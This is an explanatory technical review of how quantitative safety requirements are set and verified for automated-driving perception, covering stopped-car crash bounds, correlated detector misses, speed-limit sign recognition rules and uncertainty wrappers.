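Salay and colleagues work through one pattern in full, a stopped car ahead. Their automated car drives at up to 40 km/h in a small German city, in clear summer weather and daylight. It runs an object detector called PointPillars on its lidar data 10 times a second.

Normally the automated car starts to brake gently about 35 metres from the stopped car and halts 4 metres behind it. One missed frame changes nothing, because the tracking software keeps the stopped car in memory until the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row. After that, the planning software treats the road as clear and the automated car may accelerate.

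In the worst case, this happens 19.65 metres from the stopped car, when the automated car has slowed to about 29 km/h. Five frames later it is travelling at 34 km/h and needs 15.6 metres to stop, but has only 15.3 metres left. Nine missed frames followed by five more therefore cause a crash.

The gentle approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the detector misses each frame with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least 14 misses is

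P(14 or more) = Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

To find p, the researchers tested the detector on frames showing a car ahead, taken from the KITTI driving dataset. They counted a scene as crowded if it had more than 10 objects within 40 metres. To allow for chance, they added a margin to each miss rate, using a 99% confidence interval.

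| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Share of scenes, upper limit | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous approach in 10,000. For exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car every 500 metres. The automated car covers 1.11 metres per frame at full speed, so an approach to a stopped car ends in about 0.0022 of frames. They set the crash rate at 1, so the final bound is 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 × 1 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

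At 10 frames a second, an hour contains 36,000 frames, so the bound allows 0.0079 crashes an hour, or about one every 126 hours. At 40 km/h, that is one crash roughly every 5,000 kilometres, or 3,100 miles. American drivers average about 530,000 miles between reported crashes of all kinds, while the bound covers only one of the hazards that the automated car would face.

The bound is deliberately cautious, however. Salay and colleagues count any 14 misses as a crash, even though two separate runs of nine misses would be harmless. They also assume a stopped car at every junction and limit their own car's braking to 2.86 metres per second squared, less than half that of the model driver in UN Regulation 157.

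The margins matter even more, because the formula magnifies small changes in the miss rate. Raising that rate from 5.2% to 6.7% makes 14 misses about 19 times as likely. Crowded scenes supply almost nine tenths of the total, even though the detector missed a smaller share of frames in them than in other scenes. Only 67 crowded frames were tested, so the margin more than doubles their miss rate. Testing 1,479 crowded frames and finding the same 4.5% miss rate would have cut the total to about a ninth of its value. Developers can therefore use the template to decide which data to collect next.

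A high upper bound therefore does not show that the detector is unsafe. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) describes the reverse calculation, which gives a lower bound on the danger. If even the lower bound is above the target, the car is more dangerous than the target allows, and the result is not due to a cautious analysis.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) applied the template to a camera-based detector. They sorted driving images into ten groups by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, and excluded two groups from the ODD because the detector was unreliable in them. Not driving in the conditions that use up most of a risk budget is another way to stay within it.

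Even so, their bound is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour. They describe the same tracking software and 14-frame limit, but count a single missed frame as a crash. A regulator can't use a number like that, and it shows how much the bound depends on the way missed frames are converted into crashes.

### Misses that come together

The formula for 14 misses assumes that misses in different frames are independent. If they were, this kind of crash would almost never happen. The tracking software drops the stopped car only after nine misses in a row, and even at a miss rate of 6.7%, the chance of such a run during one approach would be about one in a billion. On real roads, the crash would probably happen because something about a particular car made the detector miss it repeatedly, which the formula doesn't account for.

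Suppose one stopped car in 100 looks so odd, perhaps because a load hides its shape, that the detector misses it in every frame. The chance of a dangerous approach rises from about 0.0001 to about 0.0101, and the bound goes from one crash in 126 hours to one in about 75 minutes. The test on single frames might not reveal any difference. If the detector missed every frame of the odd cars and 4.2% of the frames of other cars, its overall miss rate would still be 5.2%.

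Assuming that misses are independent also makes the requirement for the detector much too lenient. Suppose the risk budget allows one crash with a stopped car per 100,000 hours. The car meets 80 stopped cars an hour, so it may hit one in eight million of them. Under the independence formula, a detector could meet that target while missing a stopped car in 4.6% of frames, only slightly less often than PointPillars did. But if some cars are invisible to the detector in every frame, they must make up less than one in eight million stopped cars, whatever the average miss rate is.

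Salay and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They consider it reasonable to assume that errors are independent for typical cars, or when raindrops cause the errors, but not for unusual cars or for paint that reflects laser light badly. They want separate formulas for typical and unusual cars.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example from the KITTI dataset. A detector followed a car for some time, then missed it for three frames before finding it again. It probably missed the car because the car was far away and its black surfaces absorbed laser pulses. Before the misses, the tracking software might have put the probability that the car existed at 99.9%. After three misses, that probability would fall to 11% if the software treated them as independent, each with a 5% chance, but only to 87.5% if it allowed for misses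 that persist. Software that treats misses as independent may therefore discard a real car when the detector temporarily fails to detect it.

False positives persist too. In another KITTI recording, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together looked like a vehicle for several frames. The detector gave each detection only a 15% chance of being real. But in a simplified calculation, software that treated four such detections as independent evidence would calculate a 99.8% probability that the vehicle existed.

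Motro and Ghosh tested tracking software that allowed for both persistent false positives and persistent misses on 281 vehicles. With their best detector, allowing for persistent false positives raised a standard tracking score from 81.4 to 86.6, while allowing for persistent misses raised it only from 86.4 to 86.6. Persistent misses could still be dangerous, because the score averages over everything the software tracks, whereas a crash budget may depend on one car in eight million.

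### A limit for German motorways

In *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues from Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye start from the mean time between failures, where a failure is a collision. German motorways had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries in 2019, over 252.8 billion kilometres of driving. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one such accident about every 130,000 hours. The researchers think an automated vehicle should be 10 to 100 times better, which means at least a million hours between failures.

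Their formula multiplies the rate of perception errors by the share of driving time in which an error would cause a crash, to get the crash rate. To estimate that share, they used 150 hours of traffic filmed by drones over German motorways. They counted the time when the vehicle in front was braking, or when the car behind could reach it within five seconds. This came to 19.9% of driving time. Dividing the crash target of 10⁻⁶ per hour by 0.199 gives a permitted rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour, or one in 200,000 hours.

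The paper's introduction rounds this to an error rate below 10⁻⁵ without giving a unit, although its conclusion specifies errors per hour. At 10 frames a second, a supplier who read only the introduction and assumed errors per frame would allow 36,000 times as many errors.

Oboril and colleagues assume that any miss in a dangerous situation causes a collision, however short the miss, but in the stopped-car example 13 missed frames did no harm. They also assume that the planning software makes no mistakes and that perception errors are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. Heavy rain could make that last assumption false, because it makes drivers brake and makes objects harder to detect.

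The calculation leaves out false alarms, with some justification. By its figures, a false alarm at 130 km/h causes a severe crash only if the car brakes hard for about a second while another vehicle follows less than 20 metres behind.

To show the model working in the other direction, Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft. It made three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. They count every frame as a new situation, which gives 12.1 errors an hour (the paper prints "errors/second") and 0.4 hours between collisions. Counting the three misses as three errors would give about 2.3 hours between collisions. They accept that the length of a miss should matter and plan to add it to the model.

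Neither figure is good evidence about commercial cars. PointPillars is an academic detector that finds about 90% of objects, and the researchers assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still. The recordings also did not come from motorways, because no public dataset of motorway perception was large enough.

### Sharing the limit among distances and sensors

A missed car 30 metres ahead is more urgent than one 180 metres ahead, so Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set a separate error rate limit for each distance in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*. They start from a human accident rate of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, based on American figures. They use recorded traffic to simulate the perception component missing the vehicle ahead for one second, and find how often this would cause a collision at each distance. They then choose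 the limits that need the least test driving to verify.

| Distance to the missed vehicle | Permitted misses per hour |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25 m | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 25 to 50 m | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 75 to 100 m | 8.23 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 175 to 200 m | 1.56 × 10⁻³ |

They also limit the error in measured position. For a car doing 130 km/h behind one doing 80 km/h, the measurement of a distance of about 110 metres may be off by up to 17 metres. This limit allows collisions at a speed difference of up to 50 km/h, whereas Oboril and colleagues treat anything above 30 km/h as likely to cause severe or fatal injuries. The 17 metres might therefore be far too large.

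The next step uses Shapley values to divide the limit between the camera and the lidar. In game theory, these values divide a team's winnings among its players according to how much each player adds, averaged over all the teams that player could join. Here the players are the accuracy, miss rate and false-positive rate of each sensor's detector. Yu and colleagues varied the quality of both detectors' outputs, fed those outputs to tracking software, and fitted a linear formula to the results. A change in the lidar detector's miss rate affected the final miss rate almost eight times as much as the same change in the camera's.

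That comparison could help a team decide which detector to improve first, but it is much less convincing as a way to reach a limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶. The formula's coefficients have five decimal places, so changing the last digit by one changes a coefficient by 10⁻⁵, which is more than the entire limit. The formula is also a straight line fitted to ordinary performance, so there is little reason to trust its predictions for errors that almost never happen.

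Yu and colleagues' test doesn't support their conclusion that the two improved detectors meet the requirement, because they compare a miss rate per frame with a limit per hour. The reported miss rate is 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ per frame. At KITTI's 10 frames a second, the detectors would miss a vehicle about five times an hour, more than 800,000 times the limit. The test recordings also contain only 5,793 frames, less than ten minutes of driving. The researchers ran them 1,000 times with different artificial errors, but this doesn't add any new roads or vehicles.

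### Runway signs and a 10% miss rate

Aviation has a longer tradition of dividing up failure probabilities. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies this method to a task close to reading traffic signs. An aircraft system uses a camera to detect No Entry signs while the pilot taxis, and warns the crew if they approach one.

The pilot is still responsible for seeing the sign, so a failure of the warning counts as minor, and aviation guidance allows it once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers had previously allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight to missed signs. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so the permitted rate is half that, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

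The network examines 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses seven or more. If the images are independent, a miss rate of 12.4% per image would use up the whole budget, so Pai sets the limit at 10%. At that rate, the chance of seven or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. Missing one image in ten is good enough here because the system has 12 chances to find the sign and the pilot is watching too.

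Pai admits that the images are not independent, since they come from one camera approaching one sign, but assumes independence only to set the requirements and requires engineers to verify them on realistic sequences of images. This check is enough only if it covers the limit for whole signs as well as the limit for single images. A network that missed every image of one sign in ten, and no others, would meet the 10% limit for single images but fail to confirm 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit for whole signs.

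The same weakness affects Pai's estimate that a test needs about 26,400 independent images. If each sign supplies 12 images that tend to succeed or fail together, the test needs many more images, from many different signs. Pai also leaves out false positives and misread signs, and says this omission makes the present requirements too optimistic.

### Which limits can be tested

The rule of three gives how much error-free evidence each limit would need. The stopped-car row uses the illustrative budget of one crash per 100,000 hours.

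| Limit | Evidence needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Lala, easy conditions: one error in 18 million decisions | 55 million critical decisions |
| Stopped car: one dangerous approach in 8 million | 24 million stopped cars |
| Oboril and colleagues: 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour | 600,000 hours |
| Yu and colleagues, 25 to 50 metres: 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour | 510,000 hours |
| Pai: 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per taxi operation | 15,000 taxi operations |

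Only Pai's limit is easy to test, mainly because the failure is minor and a pilot is watching. At 10 decisions an hour, Lala's 55 million decisions would take 5.5 million hours of driving, as long as testing the death rate directly, so dividing a target by the number of decisions doesn't by itself make it easier to test. The motorway model reduces the driving needed by a factor of five, because an error in that model is dangerous only a fifth of the time.

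The larger saving comes from counting missed detections instead of waiting for crashes. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each meeting 80 stopped cars an hour, would meet 24 million in 100 hours. Recording these encounters is easier than finding out which cars the detector missed. Software can find some of the misses by comparing early frames with later ones, in which the stopped car is close and obvious, or with data from another sensor. The most important misses are those where no sensor detects the car in any frame, and neither check would find them.

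Developers can also divide the limit between two sensors. If the camera and the lidar each miss one stopped car in 3,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same car only once in nine million. Each sensor would then need an error-free test on only about 9,000 stopped cars. But a black car at night may be hard to detect with the camera and also absorb the lidar's pulses. If both sensors miss one stopped car in 100,000 for such reasons, the combined rate is at least 80 times the limit, and two separate tests on 9,000 cars would probably not reveal the problem. Yu and colleagues leave such shared causes to future research.

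Lala adds that different kinds of sensor can back each other up more easily in detecting an object than in classifying it. That limits how much this approach can help with reading speed-limit signs.

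## Three ways to write a requirement for reading signs

European law already sets a minimum percentage for recognising speed limits correctly, though it applies to driver assistance. Since 2024, new cars sold in the European Union have had to include intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which shows the driver the current limit and either warns them or holds the car back when they exceed it. Engineers who specify perception for an ADS could borrow that percentage. They could instead limit the share of signs that the car misreads on approach, or require the perception component to report how likely it is to be wrong.

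### A percentage of the distance driven

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires an ISA system to determine the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance on a test drive. The system must also reach at least 80% on urban roads, on non-urban roads, and on motorways or dual carriageways. It may use a camera, map data or both, so the percentages measure the accuracy of the system's speed limit, not how well the camera reads signs.

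The test drive covers 400 km of public road, with at least a quarter of the distance on each type of road and at least 15% in darkness. The manufacturer, the testing body and the approval authority agree on the route in advance. The requirement applies only to signs that are undamaged, uncovered and in view for at least a second, and it excludes fog, heavy rain, snow and blinding sunlight. While the rule was a draft, ETSC objected that these exclusions could leave real accuracy well below 90%, and asked for at least 95%.

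A score based on distance also gives little weight to limits that apply for only a short stretch. Suppose the limit changes 200 times along the route, and the system gets 50 of the changes wrong, each for 600 metres. It shows the wrong limit for 30 km, so it scores 92.5% and passes, even though it got a quarter of the changes wrong.

Thatcham Research, a centre funded by British insurers, found much the same pattern on real roads. Its engineers drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles and recorded whether each car displayed the correct limit whenever the limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports the results:

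| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The Tesla and the BMW were almost level when measured by distance, but the Tesla was wrong at nearly twice as many speed limit changes. The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph, while the BMW's were much larger. Neither percentage measures the size of the errors. The testers also saw limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5 mph and 100 mph.

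Thatcham wants regulators to score the changes too, and its chief engineer for driver assistance suggested a minimum of 90%. Euro NCAP, which awards new cars their safety stars, has moved in that direction. Its draft protocol *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024) offered points for exceeding 80% by distance and 80% by event, over at least 2,000 km in several countries. The MG's result in Thatcham's test would have fallen short on events. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* reports that Euro NCAP has since introduced on-road checks of speed-limit alerts.

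None of these percentages would be acceptable for a car with no driver. With ISA, the driver remains responsible for obeying the real limit, and the regulation requires the user manual to explain this. A robotaxi that covered 200 km a day could meet the 90% standard while following the wrong limit for 20 km every day.

The ISA deadline is also too late for an ADS. An ISA system must determine the limit no later than two seconds after the car passes a sign. At 100 km/h, the car is then 56 metres beyond the sign. The car on the country road had to start braking 123 metres before its 60 sign, so a system that just met the deadline would supply the limit about 180 metres too late.

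The excluded conditions are also a problem, because an ADS that operates in snow needs a requirement for snow. A human driver who cannot read a snow-covered sign may still remember the limit or slow down. The European Commission did not intend its percentage for automated driving, and it allows ISA to switch itself off while an automated system controls the car's speed.

The regulation's rules on upkeep would be worth copying. Manufacturers must ensure that the system stays as reliable as the regulation requires for at least 14 years after they build the car, and must offer map updates, free for the first seven years. A requirement that applied only on the day of approval would not cover lenses scratched later or new sign designs.

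### The share of signs misread on approach

For an ADS, engineers can start from the point at which the car must act. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. It takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 3) = 6.9 + 32.2 = 39 metres.

If the sign comes into view 80 metres away, the car has 41 metres, or about three seconds, to read it. At 10 frames a second, that gives the perception component 29 frames. Engineers could then require that fewer than one stop sign in 10,000 is still misread or missed when the car is 39 metres away. The figure of one in 10,000 is illustrative, and in practice it should come from the risk budget.

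Random errors in single frames hardly matter here. If the component had a 10% chance of misreading each frame, independently of the others, the chance of at least 15 wrong frames out of 29 would be about one in 50 million. Even at 20%, a majority of the frames would be wrong for about 1.4 signs in 10,000, which is close to the limit.

As in the stopped-car example, persistent errors matter much more. If one stop sign in 1,000 has a sticker or a layer of dirt that makes the component misread it in every frame, the car misses ten times as many signs as the requirement allows. These signs add only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate per frame, so a component that is wrong in 0.1% of frames can be more dangerous than one that is wrong in 20% of them. Gauerhof (2024) similarly argues in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that the method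 that scores best on a benchmark may not be good enough, while one with a lower average may be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

Experiments on German signs suggest that much of the error persists across successive images of the same sign. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, a network misread 7.89% of images that had simulated rain, dirt and similar defects. A majority vote over ten successive images of each sign reduced the error rate to 3.69%. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been wrong in at most about 0.06% of cases.

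The requirement also has to specify the speed. At 70 km/h, the same car needs 73 metres to stop, which leaves it 7 metres and only three complete frames to read the sign. With so few frames, random errors matter. If each frame has a 10% chance of being wrong, two or more of the three will be wrong for 2.8% of signs. The designers could make the car brake harder, approach such junctions more slowly, or use a camera that can read the sign from further away.

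By the rule of three, supporting a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 distinct signs read without an error, or about 47,000 with one misread. Driving past the same sign every day tests the component in different light and weather but does not add a new sign to the sample. Even if the component read all 421 test signs in the German benchmark correctly, the result would support a limit of only about 0.7%, seventy times the required one.

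One in 10,000 may still not be strict enough. If each robotaxi in a fleet of 3,000 encountered 100 stop signs a day, the fleet could misread 30 signs a day and still meet the requirement. Checking against a map of stop sign positions would catch many of those errors, but not errors at temporary signs.

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, used a similar method to derive a requirement for a car approaching a British pedestrian crossing at 60 km/h. From 50 metres away, its detector must identify anyone on or near the crossing and locate them to within 50 cm. It may miss a person in at most one frame in five, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame.

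The derivation contains a mistake. The paper assumes that the car slows by about 20 km/h per second and concludes that it needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate, the car would stop in 25 metres once it started braking. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without slowing down. The mistake makes the requirement stricter here, but with the gentler braking in the stop-sign example, the car would need 55 metres, so 50 would be too short.

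Gauerhof and colleagues then found that they could not use a public dataset of street videos to show that a detector met their requirements. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe, so they included no British pelican crossings, and they also lacked fog and people with umbrellas. Most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. On a standard measure, the detector missed 29% of people overall and 47% of those who appeared smallest. The researchers could not test the limit of one frame in five because they did not have the rest of the processing software.

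### A limit on stated uncertainty

A per-approach error rate is an average over all the signs in a test, so it does not help a car decide whether to trust its reading of the sign in front of it, which may be clear or half hidden by rain. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced a method for making that decision, developed by researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute.

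An uncertainty wrapper is software built around a perception component. For each of the component's outputs, the wrapper reports an upper bound on the chance that the output is wrong. It bases this bound on measurements of conditions that affect the image, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and does not examine the network's internal workings. If the bound is above a set limit, the car can slow down, switch to a simpler and better-proven method, or stop safely.

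Developers build the wrapper in three steps:

- A decision tree sorts training images into groups with different error rates. One group might contain small signs in heavy rain, and another large signs in dry weather.
- The developers run the component on a separate set of images, called calibration data, and count its errors in each group.
- They calculate an upper bound on each group's error rate at a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. On the road, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and reports its bound.

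A separate check estimates whether the car is outside the conditions the developers built the component for. If they built it to read German signs, a GPS position in France would be a warning.

The bound depends on how much data each group contains. At 99.9% confidence, a group of n independent cases with no errors has a bound of about 6.9/n. (The rule of three uses 3 instead of 6.9 because its confidence level is 95%.) A group of 200 error-free cases, the minimum size in the Fraunhofer study of image series, therefore has a bound of about 3.4%. A bound of 0.01% would require 69,000 error-free cases in that group.

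The groups also have hard edges, so a tiny change in the measured rain can move an image into another group and abruptly change its bound. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, tried to soften those edges and found that doing so improved some measures of quality but worsened others.

### What the wrapper achieved on German signs

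The 2023 study of image series extended the wrapper to repeated images of the same sign. Each series showed one physical sign, and the researchers used 522 series for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for the final test. They made 28 versions of each calibration and test series by adding simulated weather and lens defects based on German weather records and street locations, then took ten successive images from each version.

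After each image, the car in the study chooses a label by a vote among its readings so far. The new wrapper uses four more inputs to estimate how reliable the vote is: the share of readings that agree with it, the number of readings so far, the number of different labels among them, and the total certainty of the readings that agree. The first and last were enough to produce the best result.

The researchers compared this wrapper with three simpler ways of combining the bounds from separate images. The table shows the result each simple rule would give after three readings with bounds of 10%, 5% and 2%. It also gives the Brier score from the experiment, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better.

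| Method | Combined bound in the example | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the bounds, as if errors were independent | 0.01% | 0.0490 |
| Take the lowest | 2% | 0.0481 |
| Take the highest | 10% | 0.0588 |
| New wrapper | Depends on the calibration data | 0.0356 |

Multiplying the bounds was the most overconfident method, because the same rain or dirt can cause errors in every image. Taking the highest bound was overcautious but hardly ever underestimated the danger. A developer who looked only at the Brier score would still prefer multiplying, because it scored better.

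The new wrapper gave its lowest bound, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, in 65.9% of cases. The original wrapper, which processes one image at a time, gave its own lowest bound in just over half as many cases, and that bound was more than twice as high. The researchers measured no overconfidence in the new wrapper's estimates on the test signs.

These are good results for a network that misreads one image in 13, but they would be hard for a car to use. If the car's limit were 0.72%, it would have to slow down or take some other precaution in about a third of cases. That limit is still 72 times the illustrative limit of one stop sign in 10,000.

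The stated confidence is also too high if the bound is meant to cover new signs. The calibration data contain thousands of series but only 392 physical signs. If each sign counts as one trial, even a perfect record on all 392 would support a bound no lower than about 1.8% at 99.9% confidence. The study could reach 0.72% only by counting many images of the same signs. The simulated versions provide evidence about different weather, but not about how the network would handle a sign with an unusual sticker.

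A more basic limitation is that each bound applies only to the average error rate in a group of similar images. In a group with an error rate of 0.7%, the network might have a small chance of misreading every sign, or it might always misread one particular sign in 140 and read the rest correctly. The wrapper would put a stickered sign on a sunny day in a group with a low bound unless it measured something that revealed the sticker. The bound is valid only if road conditions resemble those in the calibration data, including conditions nobody thought to measure.

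Another way to estimate uncertainty is to compare several models. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) trains several to detect stop signs and uses the spread in their confidence as a rough proxy for uncertainty. This method needs no list of weather conditions, but models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. Gerber and colleagues report that an earlier comparison by Jöckel and Kläs found wrappers especially useful when training data were limited or conditions were poor, although Kläs had helped invent them.

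*Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) calculates bounds on the probability of each label as a classifier learns. In a test on ten German signs, the bounds justified trusting the classifier on at most one sign after 1,000 training images and on three after 10,000. For one of the others, the bounds correctly showed that the classifier could not give a reliable answer, which is useful but leaves the car without a reading.

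### Putting the numbers into a safety case

A wrapper's warnings can also count as evidence in a safety case. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how, using a made-up stop-sign detector for German roads. The example counts a failure only if the detector misses a stop sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The chance of such a failure must be below 0.002 per image, at 99.99% confidence.

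With testing alone, the detector may miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images. That is less than the 200 that a rate of 0.002 would suggest, because the calculation has to allow for luck. Kläs and colleagues then add the other ways in which the system could fail or catch a failure:

failure probability ≤ t × (1 − o − d) + o × (1 − g)

Here t is the upper bound on the miss rate from testing, d is the share of misses that a wrapper or similar monitor detects, o is the share of use outside the intended conditions, and g is the share of that use that the car detects. When the car doesn't detect such use, they assume the worst case, in which the detector always fails.

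The table shows the highest value of t that still meets the target as each factor is added to the calculation. The last column assumes that 0.1% of the test labels are wrong and that every wrong label hides a real failure.

| Factors included | Permitted t | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 0.05% of use is out of scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| A monitor detects 30% of misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
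| Satellite positioning detects about half of out-of-scope use | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The 30% is a cautious figure. In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but with so few misses the data support only 30% at the required confidence.

In the simplest case, wrong labels reduce the permitted number of misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, demonstrate a tool that looks for such mistakes. An algorithm picks out traffic-sign images whose labels look doubtful, people check them, and the tool saves the steps and the conclusion so that an outside assessor can repeat the work.

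The least well-supported number in the formula is o, because it depends partly on expert judgement. The share of out-of-scope use that the car detects can be just as hard to establish. Kläs and colleagues accept an estimate of the share detected by satellite positioning, because data on where vehicles travel can support it. They also recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar images as a final safeguard. But they doubt that anyone can measure how well these detectors work, since nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions.

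The example also counts images instead of signs. If the 100,000 images came from approaches of 29 frames each, they would show about 3,450 signs. A detector that missed five of those signs in all 29 frames would have 145 misses and pass. Counted by sign, five misses out of 3,450 give an upper bound on the miss rate of about 0.57% at the same confidence, nearly three times the target. Kläs and colleagues mention dependence between data points as a threat to test quality but leave it out of the calculation. Engineers can fix this by counting each sign as one trial in the same formula.

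### What a pass would prove

The three kinds of requirement rest on very different amounts of evidence:

| Requirement | Evidence | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| EU speed assistance | One drive of up to 400 km | The system determined the correct limit for most of an agreed route, leaving out bad weather and damaged signs |
| Per-approach error rate | About 30,000 distinct signs with no errors | The component misreads fewer than one sign in 10,000 under conditions like those in the test |
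| Uncertainty wrapper | 392 signs for calibration and 392 for testing, in simulated weather | The average error rate is below the stated bound within each group of similar images |

The EU regulation has a second test that sounds more like a sign-reading requirement. The testers put up at least three speed-limit signs that are not on the car's map, and the system must read every one correctly. A system that misread one sign in five would still have a 51% chance of passing a test with three signs. Euro NCAP acknowledges a similar limitation in its longer road test for lorries, which it does not intend as statistically significant evidence.

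Two imaginary sign readers both misread one sign in 1,000, but the requirements treat them differently. Reader A misreads signs in clear weather because of stickers, and gives no warning. Reader B makes mistakes only in heavy rain, which accounts for 2% of the signs it meets. It misreads 5% of those signs, and its wrapper flags every reading in heavy rain as unreliable.

Both readers would almost certainly pass the EU test, which excludes heavy rain and in which one misread sign in 1,000 would barely affect the result. Both would fail a per-approach limit of one in 10,000. That is right for reader A but may be too strict for reader B, because a car can slow down when its sign reader signals that it may be wrong. A limit of 0.72% on the stated uncertainty would suit reader B, but it would let a car using reader A drive on past the stickered signs, because reader A's average error rate in clear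 weather is well below the limit.

Engineers could combine the last two requirements by limiting the share of signs that the component misreads without a warning by the time the car must act. Reader A would then fail and reader B would pass. The combined requirement would also need a limit on how often the component may give a warning. Otherwise, a reader could pass by giving a warning for every sign, and the car would drive very slowly through every junction.
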